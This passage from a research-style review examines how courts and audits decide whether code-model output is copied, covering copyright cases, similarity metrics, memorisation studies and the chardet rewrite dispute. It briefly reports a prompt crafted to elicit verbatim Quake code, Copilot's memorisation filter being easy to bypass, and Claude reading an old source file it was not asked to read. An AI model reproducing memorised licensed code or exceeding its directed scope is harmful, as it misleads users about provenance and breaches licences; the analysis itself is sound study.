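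The competitors had copied 84% of Compulife's code. After filtering, only 27 of 347 lines (7.78%) were both copied and protected, and Brasher agreed that this was not a significant amount. The court had already held that the competitors copied the code, so the 7.78% figure would be a poor guide to origin because it excludes copied lines that were not protected.

Brasher nevertheless reversed the copyright ruling because the trial judge had never considered the order of the code as a whole. The code's twelve major components came in a fixed sequence, from the customer's state and date of birth to the insurer's minimum rating. Brasher held that a court must treat such an arrangement as an element in its own right. Walker had not said when a judge should do this.

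He did not decide whether copyright protects this arrangement. A court might conclude that compatibility dictated it, because the software returned an error unless the sequence matched Compulife's database. The sequence is stronger as evidence of origin. Twelve items have about 479 million possible orders. Programmers would consider only a small fraction of these, but someone who knew nothing of Compulife's system would still be unlikely to choose the same one.

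Judge Reyna approved a similar division of the work in *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide and copyright claims from the same lawsuits. SAS sells a data-analysis system that customers operate by writing programs in the SAS Language. World Programming built a competing system that runs the same programs. SAS claimed that World Programming had copied its input formats, meaning the vocabulary and syntax that customers use, and the designs its system uses to present results. It did not allege that any lines of code had been copied.

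The trial judge followed the 2020 *Compulife* ruling and held a hearing on what copyright protected before allowing a jury to compare the works. World Programming showed that an early version of the SAS system was in the public domain and that many of the current formats and designs were identical or nearly identical to those in that version. It also showed that anyone may use the SAS Language. SAS then had to identify what was still protected, but it argued only that its work was creative. The judge excluded SAS's expert, who had not filtered out any unprotected material, and dismissed the case.

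Reyna upheld the dismissal. He wrote that an owner cannot simply declare elements protectable "because they are creative or because other choices exist". Judge Newman dissented, and Crouch (2023) reports in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function* that she called the ruling a "far-reaching change" that neither precedent nor good policy supported.

Under these rules, what a court removes from the comparison depends partly on how the parties argue their case. A standard routine can stay in because the defendant failed to prove it was standard, and an original one can be removed because the owner didn't defend it. This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute between two companies, but a memorisation test has to treat the same element the same way every time.

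### Whether a choice was free, and when

The number of ways to write something can change over time, a problem that arose when Google used Java in its Android phone software. Java is a programming language with a large library of ready-made functions. Sun Microsystems released it in 1996, and Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Each function has a declaration, which states its name and inputs, and implementing code, which carries out the task. The declaration of a function that returns the larger of two integers is `public static int max(int x, int y)`. Google copied the declarations of 37 groups of functions word for word so that Java programmers could use the names they already knew. It wrote nearly all the implementing code itself.

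The trial judge held that merger applied because there was only one way to write each declaration. In the Federal Circuit's *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2014), Judge O'Malley reversed that ruling. She considered the options Sun had when it wrote the declarations, not those Google had when it copied them. Sun could have called the function `Math.maximum` or `Arith.larger`. According to the law firm Skadden's *Federal Circuit Overturns Oracle v. Google* (2014), the court found that Oracle had "unlimited options" in selecting and arranging the 7,000 copied lines.

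The options open to the later programmer matter more when the question is where code came from. Once Java was in wide use, anyone who wanted a compatible function had to use the name `max`, so the declaration's presence in a new program is weak evidence of which text its author had seen. A memorisation test that adopted O'Malley's rule would still count the declaration as evidence because Sun once had a free choice, even though the later programmer did not.

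The Federal Circuit gave great weight to the existence of alternatives in *Oracle*, but nine years later, in *SAS*, it did not consider their existence enough. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the court was applying the law of a different regional circuit in each case and SAS had offered no analysis of individual elements. They still leave unclear how many real alternatives there must be before an element survives filtering.

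The dispute also covered nine lines of implementing code, a function called `rangeCheck`. It checks that the start and end of a range lie within a list, and a competent programmer could easily write something similar. The Sun engineer who wrote it later worked for Google, where he contributed two files containing it to Android. Google conceded the copying but argued that nine lines were too few to matter. The jury found infringement, and O'Malley let the verdict stand. The engineer's career and Google's concession established where the code came from. The text of such a short, routine function would have been much weaker evidence on its own.

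In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the dispute over the declarations by holding that Google's copying was fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses without the copyright owner's consent. The Court only assumed, for the sake of argument, that copyright protected the declarations, so it did not settle when a court should judge merger.

### Copilot and the missing notices

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) considered the output of a code model, writing for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. The court ruled on September 16, 2026. The plaintiffs were programmers who had published code under open-source licences on GitHub, a code-hosting website. The case concerned Codex, a code-writing tool from OpenAI, and Copilot, a related service from GitHub and OpenAI that suggests blocks of code.

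The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code and is more likely to do so as the model grows. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their own code "essentially verbatim". They said the output lacked the attribution, copyright notices and licence terms that accompanied the original code. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids removing or altering such information.

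Miller accepted that the programmers faced a large enough risk of harm to bring the claim, but he held that their allegations did not describe a removal. Someone who removes a notice has to start with a copy that contains it. By the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never had a notice. Miller did not consider their other theory, which was based on the model's input, because they had forfeited it.

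This reasoning doesn't depend on how closely the output resembles the original. Even an exact copy would fall outside the provision if Copilot generated it without the notice. The trial judge had used a test that did depend on likeness, which Sinatra (2024), in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, describes as a requirement that the work without the notice be identical to the original. Miller instead upheld the dismissal based on the words "remove or alter".

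The term "new works" does not amount to a finding about memorisation. A model can generate a memorised function one token at a time, and the result is a new copy even if every character matches the original. The court also ruled on the allegations alone, before any trial, so it did not need to decide whether the examples came from memorisation or from ordinary programming patterns.

The ruling also did not settle whether such output infringes copyright. By the time of the appeal, the complaint had one claim under the 1998 law and two for breach of contract, but none for infringement, so Miller had no reason to filter the programmers' code or compare what remained with Copilot's output. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the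 case. He too described section 1202 as narrow.

### Single cases and unknown error rates

The reasoning in these opinions has faced serious opposition, because lawyers on the losing side have every reason to attack it. The distinction between copying and protection also holds whatever the facts of a particular case. The opinions are much less helpful on how reliably a kind of evidence, such as a shared error, indicates copying, which is an empirical question.

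The parties seldom disputed copying by the time these cases reached an appeals court. Google conceded that it had copied, and Altai had conceded that Arney did. The second *Compulife* appeal treated copying as settled, and *SAS* was decided on whether copyright protected the material. *Gates Rubber* rested on an inference from access and similarity, but Bando did not contest that inference on appeal. The inference cannot be checked independently because there is no independent record of how Piderit wrote Chauffeur.

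The cases are not a random sample of similar programs either. An owner usually sues because something looks suspicious, such as a former employee's new product, and because the likely award justifies the cost. Many disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion. To estimate a false-positive rate, researchers would need the programs that resemble each other by chance but never led to a lawsuit.

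The courts did not measure how common the disputed elements were. Brasher relied on trial testimony for camel case and on "common sense" for `BirthYear`. Both conclusions are plausible, and a count of other insurance programs would probably have supported them. A judge's or an expert's impression is less reliable for less familiar elements, such as a particular order of twelve inputs. A researcher would have to test the method on many pairs of programs whose origins are known, including pairs by programmers who never saw each other's work, to learn how often it goes wrong.

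## Audits that match generated code against known code as text

In court, experts read two programs side by side, but an audit of a code model may have to compare thousands of outputs with millions of files, so researchers leave most of the comparison to software. Many audits compare the code as text, without running it. These audits all leave some matches out of the count, for example by setting a minimum length or sorting the matches by hand, though they don't use Walker's test. These choices act as a filter and can change the result severalfold.

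### Exact runs, edit distance and BLEU

The simplest measure is whether the generated code and known code share an exact run of at least a set number of characters, tokens or lines. A single changed name breaks a run in two, and both halves may then be too short to count.

Edit distance allows for small changes. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose a model writes `table = {}` where `load_prices` has `prices = {}`. Turning one name into the other takes five edits and the longer line has 11 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/11, or about 0.55. Because the measure counts characters, changing a long variable name lowers the similarity more than changing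 a short but distinctive number.

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a translation by the n-grams it shares with a human translation. BLEU-4 uses runs of one to four tokens. If the original is `for row in csv.DictReader(f):` and the model writes `line` instead of `row`, each version has ten tokens, counting punctuation.

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Also in the original | Share |
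|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |

The score is the fourth root of the product of the four shares, which is about 0.78. BLEU also lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the original, but here the lengths are equal. Many Python programmers would write this line without having seen the original, even though the score looks high.

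### JPlag and MOSS

JPlag and MOSS are plagiarism detectors that universities use on students' programs. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of syntax tokens, such as "loop begins", "assignment" or "method call". It then finds the longest run that both sequences share, marks it as used, and repeats the search until no run above a minimum length is left. If two methods of 40 and 60 syntax tokens share runs totalling 30, their average similarity is 2 × 30 / (40 + 60), or 0.6.

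JPlag ignores names, so renaming `prices` to `table` makes no difference. It also ignores the part number and the comment in `load_prices`, which are the best evidence of where the function came from. It keeps the ordinary structure and drops the unusual details, which is the opposite of what a filtered test would need.

MOSS compares fingerprints, which it selects with an algorithm called Winnowing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes the steps:

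1. The software removes spaces and comments, so `prices = {}` becomes `prices={}`.
2. It cuts the text into overlapping pieces, here of five characters: `price`, `rices`, `ices=`, `ces={` and `es={}`.
3. It turns each piece into a number called a hash. Suppose these are 61, 18, 74, 35 and 52.
4. It slides a window of four hashes along the list and keeps the smallest in each. Both windows here contain 18, so 18 is the line's only fingerprint.
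5. It divides the number of fingerprints two programs share by the number of different fingerprints in the two together.

With these settings, two programs that share any eight consecutive characters will share at least one fingerprint. MOSS also drops the most frequent fingerprints before it searches for candidates. This resembles Walker's removal of widely accepted programming practices, except that Walker relied on experts rather than counts to identify what was common.

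### Copilot's recitations

GitHub (2021) published an early audit of a code model in everyday use. A GitHub researcher examined the 453,780 Python suggestions that a trial version of Copilot gave to nearly 300 employees. Software selected the suggestions that overlapped with the training code by at least 60 "words", which is about six lines because punctuation marks counted as words. Code that the user had already typed could count towards the 60.

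About one suggestion in a thousand passed, 473 in total. Removing repeats left 185, and manual sorting excluded 144 of those. Some of the excluded suggestions were long repetitive sequences or standard lists, such as the Greek alphabet. Others were common solutions with "very few natural degrees of freedom", such as the usual way to read a list from a Wikipedia page with the BeautifulSoup library. The remaining 41 counted as recitations, roughly one for every ten weeks of one person's use.

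The manual sort resembles Walker's filter. Solutions that can be written in only a few ways fall under merger, and standard lists are close to scènes à faire. Without the sort, the reported rate would have been more than four times as high. But the people who sorted the matches had no independent evidence of where the suggestions came from. For example, Copilot may well have memorised a list of stock-market symbols, and the sort would have hidden that.

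All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. One was the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in the model's training data. A filter that removed all common code would therefore have removed clear cases of memorisation. Code can be common because many programmers wrote it independently or because many copied it from one source, and a count of files alone can't distinguish the two.

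The researcher set the minimum match length at 60 words, writing "We must set the cut somewhere" and believing that shorter matches would rarely be of great interest. The researcher did not test this minimum against code of known origin. Most of the interesting cases were well above 60 words. Nobody examined the shorter matches, so the number of recitations among them is unknown.

A better-known example from the same year is the fast inverse square root, a function from the video game Quake III Arena. It estimates 1/√x by treating the bits of a number as an integer, halving it and subtracting the result from the constant `0x5f3759df`, then refines the estimate. The blog post *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* reports that the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to reproduce the function word for word. Copilot also added a licence notice with the wrong author and terms. A second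 post, *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*, points out that the game's code is under version 2 of the GPL.

These posts were written by someone who runs a competitor to GitHub, but the match is still convincing. Slightly different constants work about as well, so efficiency does not explain why Copilot wrote this exact constant. But Ronacher's prompt was deliberately suggestive and included `float Q_`, the beginning of the function's first line, so the example proves that Copilot could reproduce the function, but not that it often did so in ordinary use. Many websites and projects have also copied the function, so the match does not show which copy the model learned from.

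### Long matches and duplicated passages

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, studied what a model repeats from its training data when it has no particular task. They gave an open model, CodeParrot, only the marker that opens a document and collected 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens. They then used a tool called Simian to find exact matches of at least six lines between the outputs and the 50 gigabytes of training data. About 57% of the outputs contained a match, and there were 40,125 different copied snippets in total.

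Yang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 381 snippets by hand. They found licence or copyright text in 216 and import statements, the lines that load libraries, in 129, with some snippets containing both. They counted all of these snippets as memorised. By their definition, a model has memorised any sufficiently long string that appears in both its output and its training data, so a match can never count as generalisation.

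The six-line minimum was Simian's default setting, and Yang and colleagues did not test it on independently written code. They had good reason to prefer long exact matches, because looser matching would flag sequences that are simply part of the language. In legal terms, a minimum length is closer to Google's argument that nine copied lines were too few to matter than it is to filtration. In an audit, it is mainly meant to make coincidental matches less likely, and it does little of that when the six lines are common imports.

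In the second large audit, *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) tested whether models could complete specific passages. They took 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept 1,000 whose last 50 tokens the model CodeGen-2B-Mono could produce from the first 100. They then gave each tested model only the middle 50 tokens and checked whether it produced the last 50 exactly. The largest model, CodeGen-16B-Mono, did so for 47% of the passages. The passages were chosen because a smaller model from the same family could complete them with a longer prompt, so the 47% figure does not estimate the rate for training code in general.

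The set admitted only passages from common files, whereas the kind of filter that courts use removes common material, as Walker told judges to do. Choosing passages that a model can complete favours predictable endings as well as memorised ones, and the researchers had no unseen code for comparison.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that the smallest CodeGen-Mono model completed 38% of the passages that were mainly dictionaries or other data, but only 6% of those that were program logic. They suggest that models resort to memorising data because it is dense and hard to generalise. This is plausible, since the entries in a table often don't follow from Python's grammar or from the task.

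They also reported BLEU scores, but a moderate score is poor evidence of memorisation. In one of their tests on English text, the smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.33, although it had not trained on the collection that the passages came from and completed only 0.1% of them exactly. That score is a rough baseline for the code models. Among these, PyCodeGPT scored 0.57 but completed only 8% of passages exactly.

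### Thresholds for copied functions

*LiCoEval* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether models give the right licence information when they output open-source code, so it first has to decide which outputs are copies. It takes its threshold from copyright law, using an empirical study to find a level of "striking similarity" that excludes independent creation. In *Gates Rubber*, striking similarity was a way to prove copying whether or not copyright protected the material, which makes it a better model for a memorisation test than the rules on protection. Setting the level by experiment is also better than using a tool's default, although such a study can show only that independent matches are rare in the code it covers. Goni (2025), in *LLM Generated Code and Open Source License Compliance*, describes the share of strikingly similar outputs as small but significant, and the findings as limited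 in scope.

In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), Colombo, Mariani and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with Java methods under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which restrict how people may license code built on the original. They left out test code, methods of fewer than ten lines and methods with little documentation, then sampled evenly across levels of length and complexity so that simple methods did not dominate. They gave ChatGPT each method's first line and description, and it wrote five versions.

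For 3.35% of the 6,917 usable methods, at least one version had a JPlag similarity above 0.7. The share rose to 19.5% when the prompt also contained the rest of the class, which is the related methods and data around the missing method. Colombo and colleagues see a risk that developers who accept some copied code will receive more of it. But the class also contains names, data and helper methods for the missing method to use, so a competent programmer given the same class would also write something closer to the original.

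In their own example, ChatGPT was given the surrounding class and closely reproduced `getSpeakerBytes()` from CoreNLP, a language-processing library. The name follows the pattern of methods that Protocol Buffers, a tool for storing data, generates automatically. The class probably contained many nearly identical methods, so ChatGPT could have adapted one of them without having memorised anything.

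Another of their examples, `minimumBribes`, is stronger evidence. Given the first line and a vague description, ChatGPT wrote a method with a JPlag similarity of 1.0, including the message "Too chaotic", which was in neither the first line nor the description. However, `minimumBribes` is a HackerRank programming exercise that requires this exact message, and many people have published solutions. ChatGPT's training data almost certainly included the exercise or a solution to it, but not necessarily the copyleft version.

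Colombo and colleagues chose a similarity threshold of 0.7 because they thought copied code should have a lot in common with its source. They then inspected some responses with similarities between 0.45 and 0.95, and judged most of those above 0.7 suspicious but few of those below it. This checked whether the threshold agreed with their own impressions. They did not compare the methods with versions written by programmers who had never seen the originals, a comparison that would have given a false-positive rate.

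### StarCoder2 before and after fine-tuning

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested an open model, StarCoder2, before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. They first used 1,000 Java passages with more than three copies in the original training data. The largest version of the model, given 250 tokens of each passage, reproduced the next 50 exactly in 54.9% of cases. After fine-tuning on 20,000 other Java files, the figure was 23.5%. The BLEU score fell much less, from 0.79 to 0.62. The fine-tuned model may still have remembered some of the passages and reproduced them with small changes, or it may have written ordinary Java that fitted the prompt.

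Their test of the fine-tuning data is more useful here because it includes an accidental control. The fine-tuning files had licences that StarCoder2's developers excluded from the original training, and the dataset's creators had removed near-copies of the earlier training files. The model should therefore have been unable to reproduce the 20,000 fine-tuning files before fine-tuning. The table gives the share of passages that the largest version completed exactly from a 100-token prompt.

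| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Two | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Three | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than three | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The model had already reached about half of its final score on the most duplicated passages before it was fine-tuned on these files. Licence text explains much of this, because the same licences appear in many other projects. In one set of 917 passages, the smallest version of the model completed 120 before fine-tuning, and 107 of those were licences.

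The counts that Salerno and colleagues report show how a simple filter that excludes licences would change the results. The smallest model completed 13% of all 917 passages before fine-tuning and 44% afterwards. Without the 284 licence passages, the figures are 2% and 34%. The filter removes most of the baseline score but less than a quarter of the final score, which makes the effect of training on these files much clearer.

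The number of licence passages that the model completed rose from 107 to 185, so the filter also discards 78 completions that fine-tuning probably caused. Licences are easy to recognise, so the result doesn't show that filtering would work as well for common program logic, where what to filter out is less obvious.

### Tracing a snippet to its source

Provenance tools search for the likely source of a piece of code. The system in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* uses embeddings to find 100 candidates and then ranks them by fingerprint. Its developers tested it on fragments cut from a collection of 100,000 snippets, and replaced some names in half the tests. They scored each search as 1 divided by the position of the correct snippet in the results. The average score was 0.11 for fragments of seven tokens, 0.69 for 30 tokens and 0.90 for 60.

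The developers also varied the filter for common fingerprints. Their standard setting, which dropped fingerprints found in more than 0.5% of documents, gave an average of 0.72 across all fragment lengths. A stricter limit of 0.1% reduced the average to 0.33, while a looser one of 2% raised it only to 0.74. Five-character pieces are often common individually even when their combination is distinctive, so removing them one at a time discards useful evidence. The same can happen when a judge filters a program piece by piece.

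This is better validation than most of the audits have, because the developers knew the true source of every fragment. But every fragment had a source in the collection, so the tests can't show how often the system would wrongly name a source for independently written code. The developers state that a match does not establish memorisation. They also treat 60 tokens, a figure from GitHub's study, as a threshold for "reliable plagiarism detection". GitHub's researcher chose that number by judgement, without testing it, and counted words and punctuation marks rather than a model's tokens.

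Similar searches can run inside coding tools. In 2021 GitHub planned to add its own search to Copilot so that users could see where a matching suggestion came from and either credit the source or reject the suggestion. Al-Kaswan and colleagues later described Copilot's memorisation filter as relatively easy to bypass.

*CodeGenLink*, an extension for Copilot, searches the web for sources of generated code and lets users set the similarity threshold. Two of its developers judged whether the links it displayed were relevant. In one set of tasks, 58% were relevant with a text similarity threshold of 0.5, and 81% with 0.8. A clone detector did better, with 88% and 100%. The developers could not measure how many sources the tool missed, because nobody knows all the true sources of generated code. A relevant link leads to similar code, which may not be the origin.

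### Where text matching is reliable and where it fails

Text matching takes little computing time. Yang and colleagues checked 20,000 outputs against CodeParrot's training data in about an hour on one 48-core machine. Text matching is also reproducible, unlike Davis's weights in *Altai*, because anyone with the same data and settings gets the same matches.

A long, unusual match is also strong evidence of memorisation by itself. Yang and colleagues searched CodeParrot's outputs for sensitive information, leaving out local network addresses and e-mail addresses that contained "example", since programmers often use these as placeholders. They found 914 e-mail addresses and 25 keys identical to ones in the training data. A random key of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, which in practice rules out a chance match.

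The first weakness of text matching is that it counts boilerplate. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* pointed out in 2021 that very common code may match without coming from the training data. Ignoring names makes this worse. Colombo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ciniselli and colleagues on a model trained on more than two million Java methods. About 10% of its predictions were exact clones of training code, but around 80% were clones if names could differ. Some of the additional matches may be renamed copies, but short pieces of Java often have the same structure by coincidence.

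The second weakness is that text matching misses rewritten code, sometimes after only a small change. StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2, produced a list of cryptocurrency addresses. Yang and colleagues found the same list on GitHub, but with a different e-mail address. The model's developers had replaced e-mail addresses in the training data, so an exact comparison with the public file would break at that line. Renaming has a similar effect. In the provenance tests, OLMoTrace, a tool that traces output through exact runs, scored only 0.44 on renamed 60-token fragments, less than half the score of the system that used embeddings and fingerprints. A looser threshold would catch more altered copies, but it would also flag more code by people who never saw the original. Of these audits, only *LiCoEval* tried to find the threshold at which that begins to happen.

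## How alike independent programs are, and how unlike rewritten ones can be

Choosing a similarity threshold requires knowing how alike independent programs usually are and how much a rewrite can differ from its original. Researchers have estimated the first from large collections of public code and the second by having AI agents rewrite whole projects.

### How much of a program already exists elsewhere

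Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, asked how much of a new project a programmer could put together if she could only paste fragments of existing code. They used 420 million lines from about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java as a stand-in for all existing code. They took every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens in each project and searched for it in the other projects. A token counted as redundant if at least one run containing it also occurred in another project.

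In their example, one project contains the line `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))`, and another contains a loop that begins `while (path[dlen] == '/')`. Both contain the eight tokens in `(path[dlen] == '/')`, so 8 of the first line's 11 tokens are redundant. These tokens are the programming language's names, operators and brackets, about seven to a line. A code model often splits a long name into several tokens, so fifty of its tokens usually cover less code than fifty of these.

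The table gives the redundant share of the median project. The first figure in each cell counts exact matches only, and the second also allows consistently changed names.

| Length of run | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3% / 98.3% | 54.5% / 97.9% | 69.5% / 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 7.8% / 59.5% | 3.2% / 48.1% | 9.6% / 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 4.1% / 14.8% | 0.9% / 9.8% | 3.9% / 23.0% |
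| 77 tokens | 2.0% / 4.5% | 0.1% / 1.6% | 1.8% / 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 1.4% / 2.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 2.6% |

A single line of code is almost never new, apart from its names. For sequences of 20 tokens, or about three lines, how much of a project also occurs elsewhere depends heavily on whether names have to match. For sequences of 77 tokens, or about eleven lines, little of a typical project occurs elsewhere. This gives some support to the 60-word minimum in GitHub's study of Copilot, which counted punctuation marks as well as words.

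Gabel and Su also measured redundancy when matches could differ by a few tokens. For Java runs of 20 tokens, with names unchanged, the redundant share rose from 9.6% for exact matches to 30.5% with two differences and 63.5% with four. For runs of 77 tokens, four differences raised it only from 1.8% to 3.3%. A near-verbatim test can therefore allow a few differences in long passages, but allowing the same number in three lines of code would also match a great deal of ordinary code.

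These percentages give the chance of finding a match somewhere in a huge collection. They suit an audit that searches a model's whole training set, but they greatly overstate the likeness of any two particular programs. They may also be too low for today's training sets. When Gabel and Su gradually enlarged the collection for one Java game, the game's redundancy rose quickly, then levelled off well before they reached the full 600,000 files. But in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019) found, in an archive of 4 billion different source files, that the number of new files had grown exponentially for more than 40 years. Redundancy that looks level at 600,000 files could still rise a good deal in a collection thousands of times larger. Gabel and Su's collection also contained no Python, the language of many memorisation tests.

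The same repetition makes code easier to predict than English prose, even for a model that only counts how often tokens follow one another.

### Convergence and copying between people

A match between two human-written programs can mean that their authors wrote the same code independently or that one copied from the other. Gabel and Su wanted to study independent writing, so they tried to exclude copying. They skipped the import lines at the start of each file, ignored C and C++ header files, and ruled out matches between files with the same content or name.

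Gabel and Su then used names as a rough way to tell whether the remaining matches were copied. People who copy code often leave the names alone, while people who arrive at the same code independently usually choose different ones. Between about 10 and 40 tokens, far more code matched when names could differ than when they had to be the same, which suggests that much of it was written independently. In longer runs the two figures were close, and Gabel and Su concluded that most of those matches were copies.

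This inference is sensible but indirect. Gabel and Su acknowledge that a copier can rename everything and that two people can independently write identical code. Two programmers may also have learned a pattern from the same textbook, which is neither direct copying nor independent invention. An early version of Gabel and Su's software could trace each match to its source, but they dropped that feature to search more code. The figures for 20 and 35 tokens therefore include an unknown amount of copying.

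On GitHub as a whole, copying is much more common than the filtered figures suggest. *DéjàVu* (Lopes and colleagues, 2017) examined 4.5 million projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript and found only 85 million different files among well over 400 million, so roughly four out of five were extra copies. Much of this is harmless, since JavaScript developers often store libraries alongside their own code, and frameworks and code generators put the same files into many projects. But a filter that relies on how often code appears on GitHub has to remove the duplicate files first, and even then shorter copied passages will remain.

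### Removing the most frequent n-grams

*CrystalBLEU* (2022) applies frequency filtering to the BLEU score, since even unrelated programs share many n-grams because of a language's syntax and coding conventions. Its published code counts every run of one to four tokens in a large sample of code and ignores the 500 most frequent when it calculates BLEU.

The earlier example shows the effect. The original had `for row in csv.DictReader(f):` and the model wrote `line` instead of `row`. Suppose the list contains `for`, `in`, the dot, both brackets, the colon and the pair `):`. The shares of matching runs are then 3 out of 4 single tokens, 6 out of 8 pairs, 6 out of 8 runs of three and 5 out of 7 runs of four. The score falls from about 0.78 to 0.74. It stays high because `csv.DictReader(f)`, though a standard way to use the library, is probably not among the 500 most frequent runs in Python.

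In its developers' tests on three datasets, the measure separated similar programs from unrelated ones better than BLEU or CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. This is good evidence that removing common n-grams reduces the background similarity that comes from the language. It is weaker evidence about memorisation, because the tests checked whether programs were similar, not whether one was derived from the other. Two students who solve the same exercise separately can write truly similar programs.

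CrystalBLEU is a statistical counterpart to Walker's removal of standard elements, using a reproducible count instead of expert testimony. But an element can be frequent without being legally standard, or the reverse.

A list of frequent n-grams would miss some code that is standard in law but rare in any general sample. For example, a judge would filter out the memory address of a light on one circuit board, or a column name that another program requires. The list's n-grams are also at most four tokens long, so it can't contain a whole standard method, such as the usual code for searching a sorted list. It may also include code that is frequent but not standard. If thousands of projects contain copies of one library, the library's n-grams may reach the list even though its author had many other ways to write it. The cut-off of 500 isn't based on any legal or statistical rule about what programmers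 have to share. A longer list would remove more library idioms, but it could also discard useful evidence, as the stricter fingerprint filter did in the provenance tests.

### The chardet dispute

A dispute over a Python library in March 2026 concerned the opposite case, a rewritten program with almost no measurable similarity to the original. The library, chardet, guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by translating Mozilla's code into Python, and it carried the Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it since 2012, wanted a faster program and a permissive licence, partly because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He produced a new version with Anthropic's Claude in five days and released it as chardet 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence.

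Pilgrim objected that the rewrite was irrelevant because Blanchard had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). He added that using a code generator gave Blanchard no additional rights. Blanchard conceded that he had not had the strict separation of a clean room, in which the people who write the new code never see the old code, as in Altai's second rewrite. He replied that this separation is only a means of ensuring that the new code is independent, and that he could show this by measuring the result. JPlag had found a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release, while most earlier releases were more than 80% similar to the one before.

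Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, later listed all the matches that JPlag found between versions 6 and 7. There were three, with 47 tokens in total:

- Two blocks of import statements matched, although they import different things.
- Both versions set up a command-line tool with the same standard library.
- A list of language codes such as "en" and "fr" matched a series of variables set to `False`, because JPlag saw a similar pattern of short values.

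A judge would filter out the first two as accepted practice, and the third is an accident of the tool. Blanchard's results also show that averages can mislead. Version 6 averaged only 3.3% similarity with version 5.2, even though it kept the old detection code unchanged, because he had added a lot of other material. The maximum similarity, still 80%, was much more informative.

A second tool, copydetect, found that both versions contain a table of related encodings, which pairs "euc-kr" with "CP949", for example. Blanchard argues that such a table records facts and that any library of this kind would need one. That is a reasonable argument about copyright, but his own records make it a weak one about origin. They show that Claude read all of `universaldetector.py`, a central file of the old version, and extracted a table of encoding names from it. Blanchard had not asked for this, though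 he had directed Claude to a few other old files, most or all of which he had written. His first reply to Pilgrim had described an empty repository with no access to the old source code. The new detection engine was already two days old when Claude read `universaldetector.py`, so that reading can't explain the engine's design.

Claude also knew chardet from its training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old design without looking anything up, it explained the main components correctly and in detail, but got one formula wrong, left out several parts and invented names for states that have none in the code. This suggests that Claude remembered the design much better than the text of the code, although it could have learned some of the design from discussions of chardet. A text comparison would not detect memory of the design.

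Blanchard's main argument for independence is that the architecture changed. The old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score, while the new one passes the text through twelve stages that gradually rule encodings out. He points out that three other encoding detectors, from Mozilla, Google and IBM, share chardet 7's core techniques of looking for marker bytes, discarding impossible encodings and scoring the rest statistically. This is useful evidence of convergence because the programs do the same task, but the three are not fully independent of chardet's ancestors. Mozilla's newer detector was written by someone who worked at Mozilla, where the original came from, and IBM's developers drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet.

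Other observers also disagreed about what the low score proved. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, noted that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score very low, although most people would agree that it derived from the original. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, took Blanchard's side on copyright. She thought Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, was probably right that nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one. Corbet and Fontana can both be right, because code can come from an earlier program without retaining its protected material.

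### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

Starting from the chardet dispute, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg measured how low such scores can go when the rewriter certainly has access to the original. For *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), they had coding agents rewrite six popular copyleft-licensed Python projects. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and respond to errors.

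An operator opened a copy of the original project, pasted in a fixed prompt, and typed only "Continue" when the agent stopped early. The agent then ran five or six behavioural tests, which compared the new program's output with the original's on the same inputs, and repaired its version. The operator never edited the code, and no prompt asked the agent to avoid a licence or hide copying.

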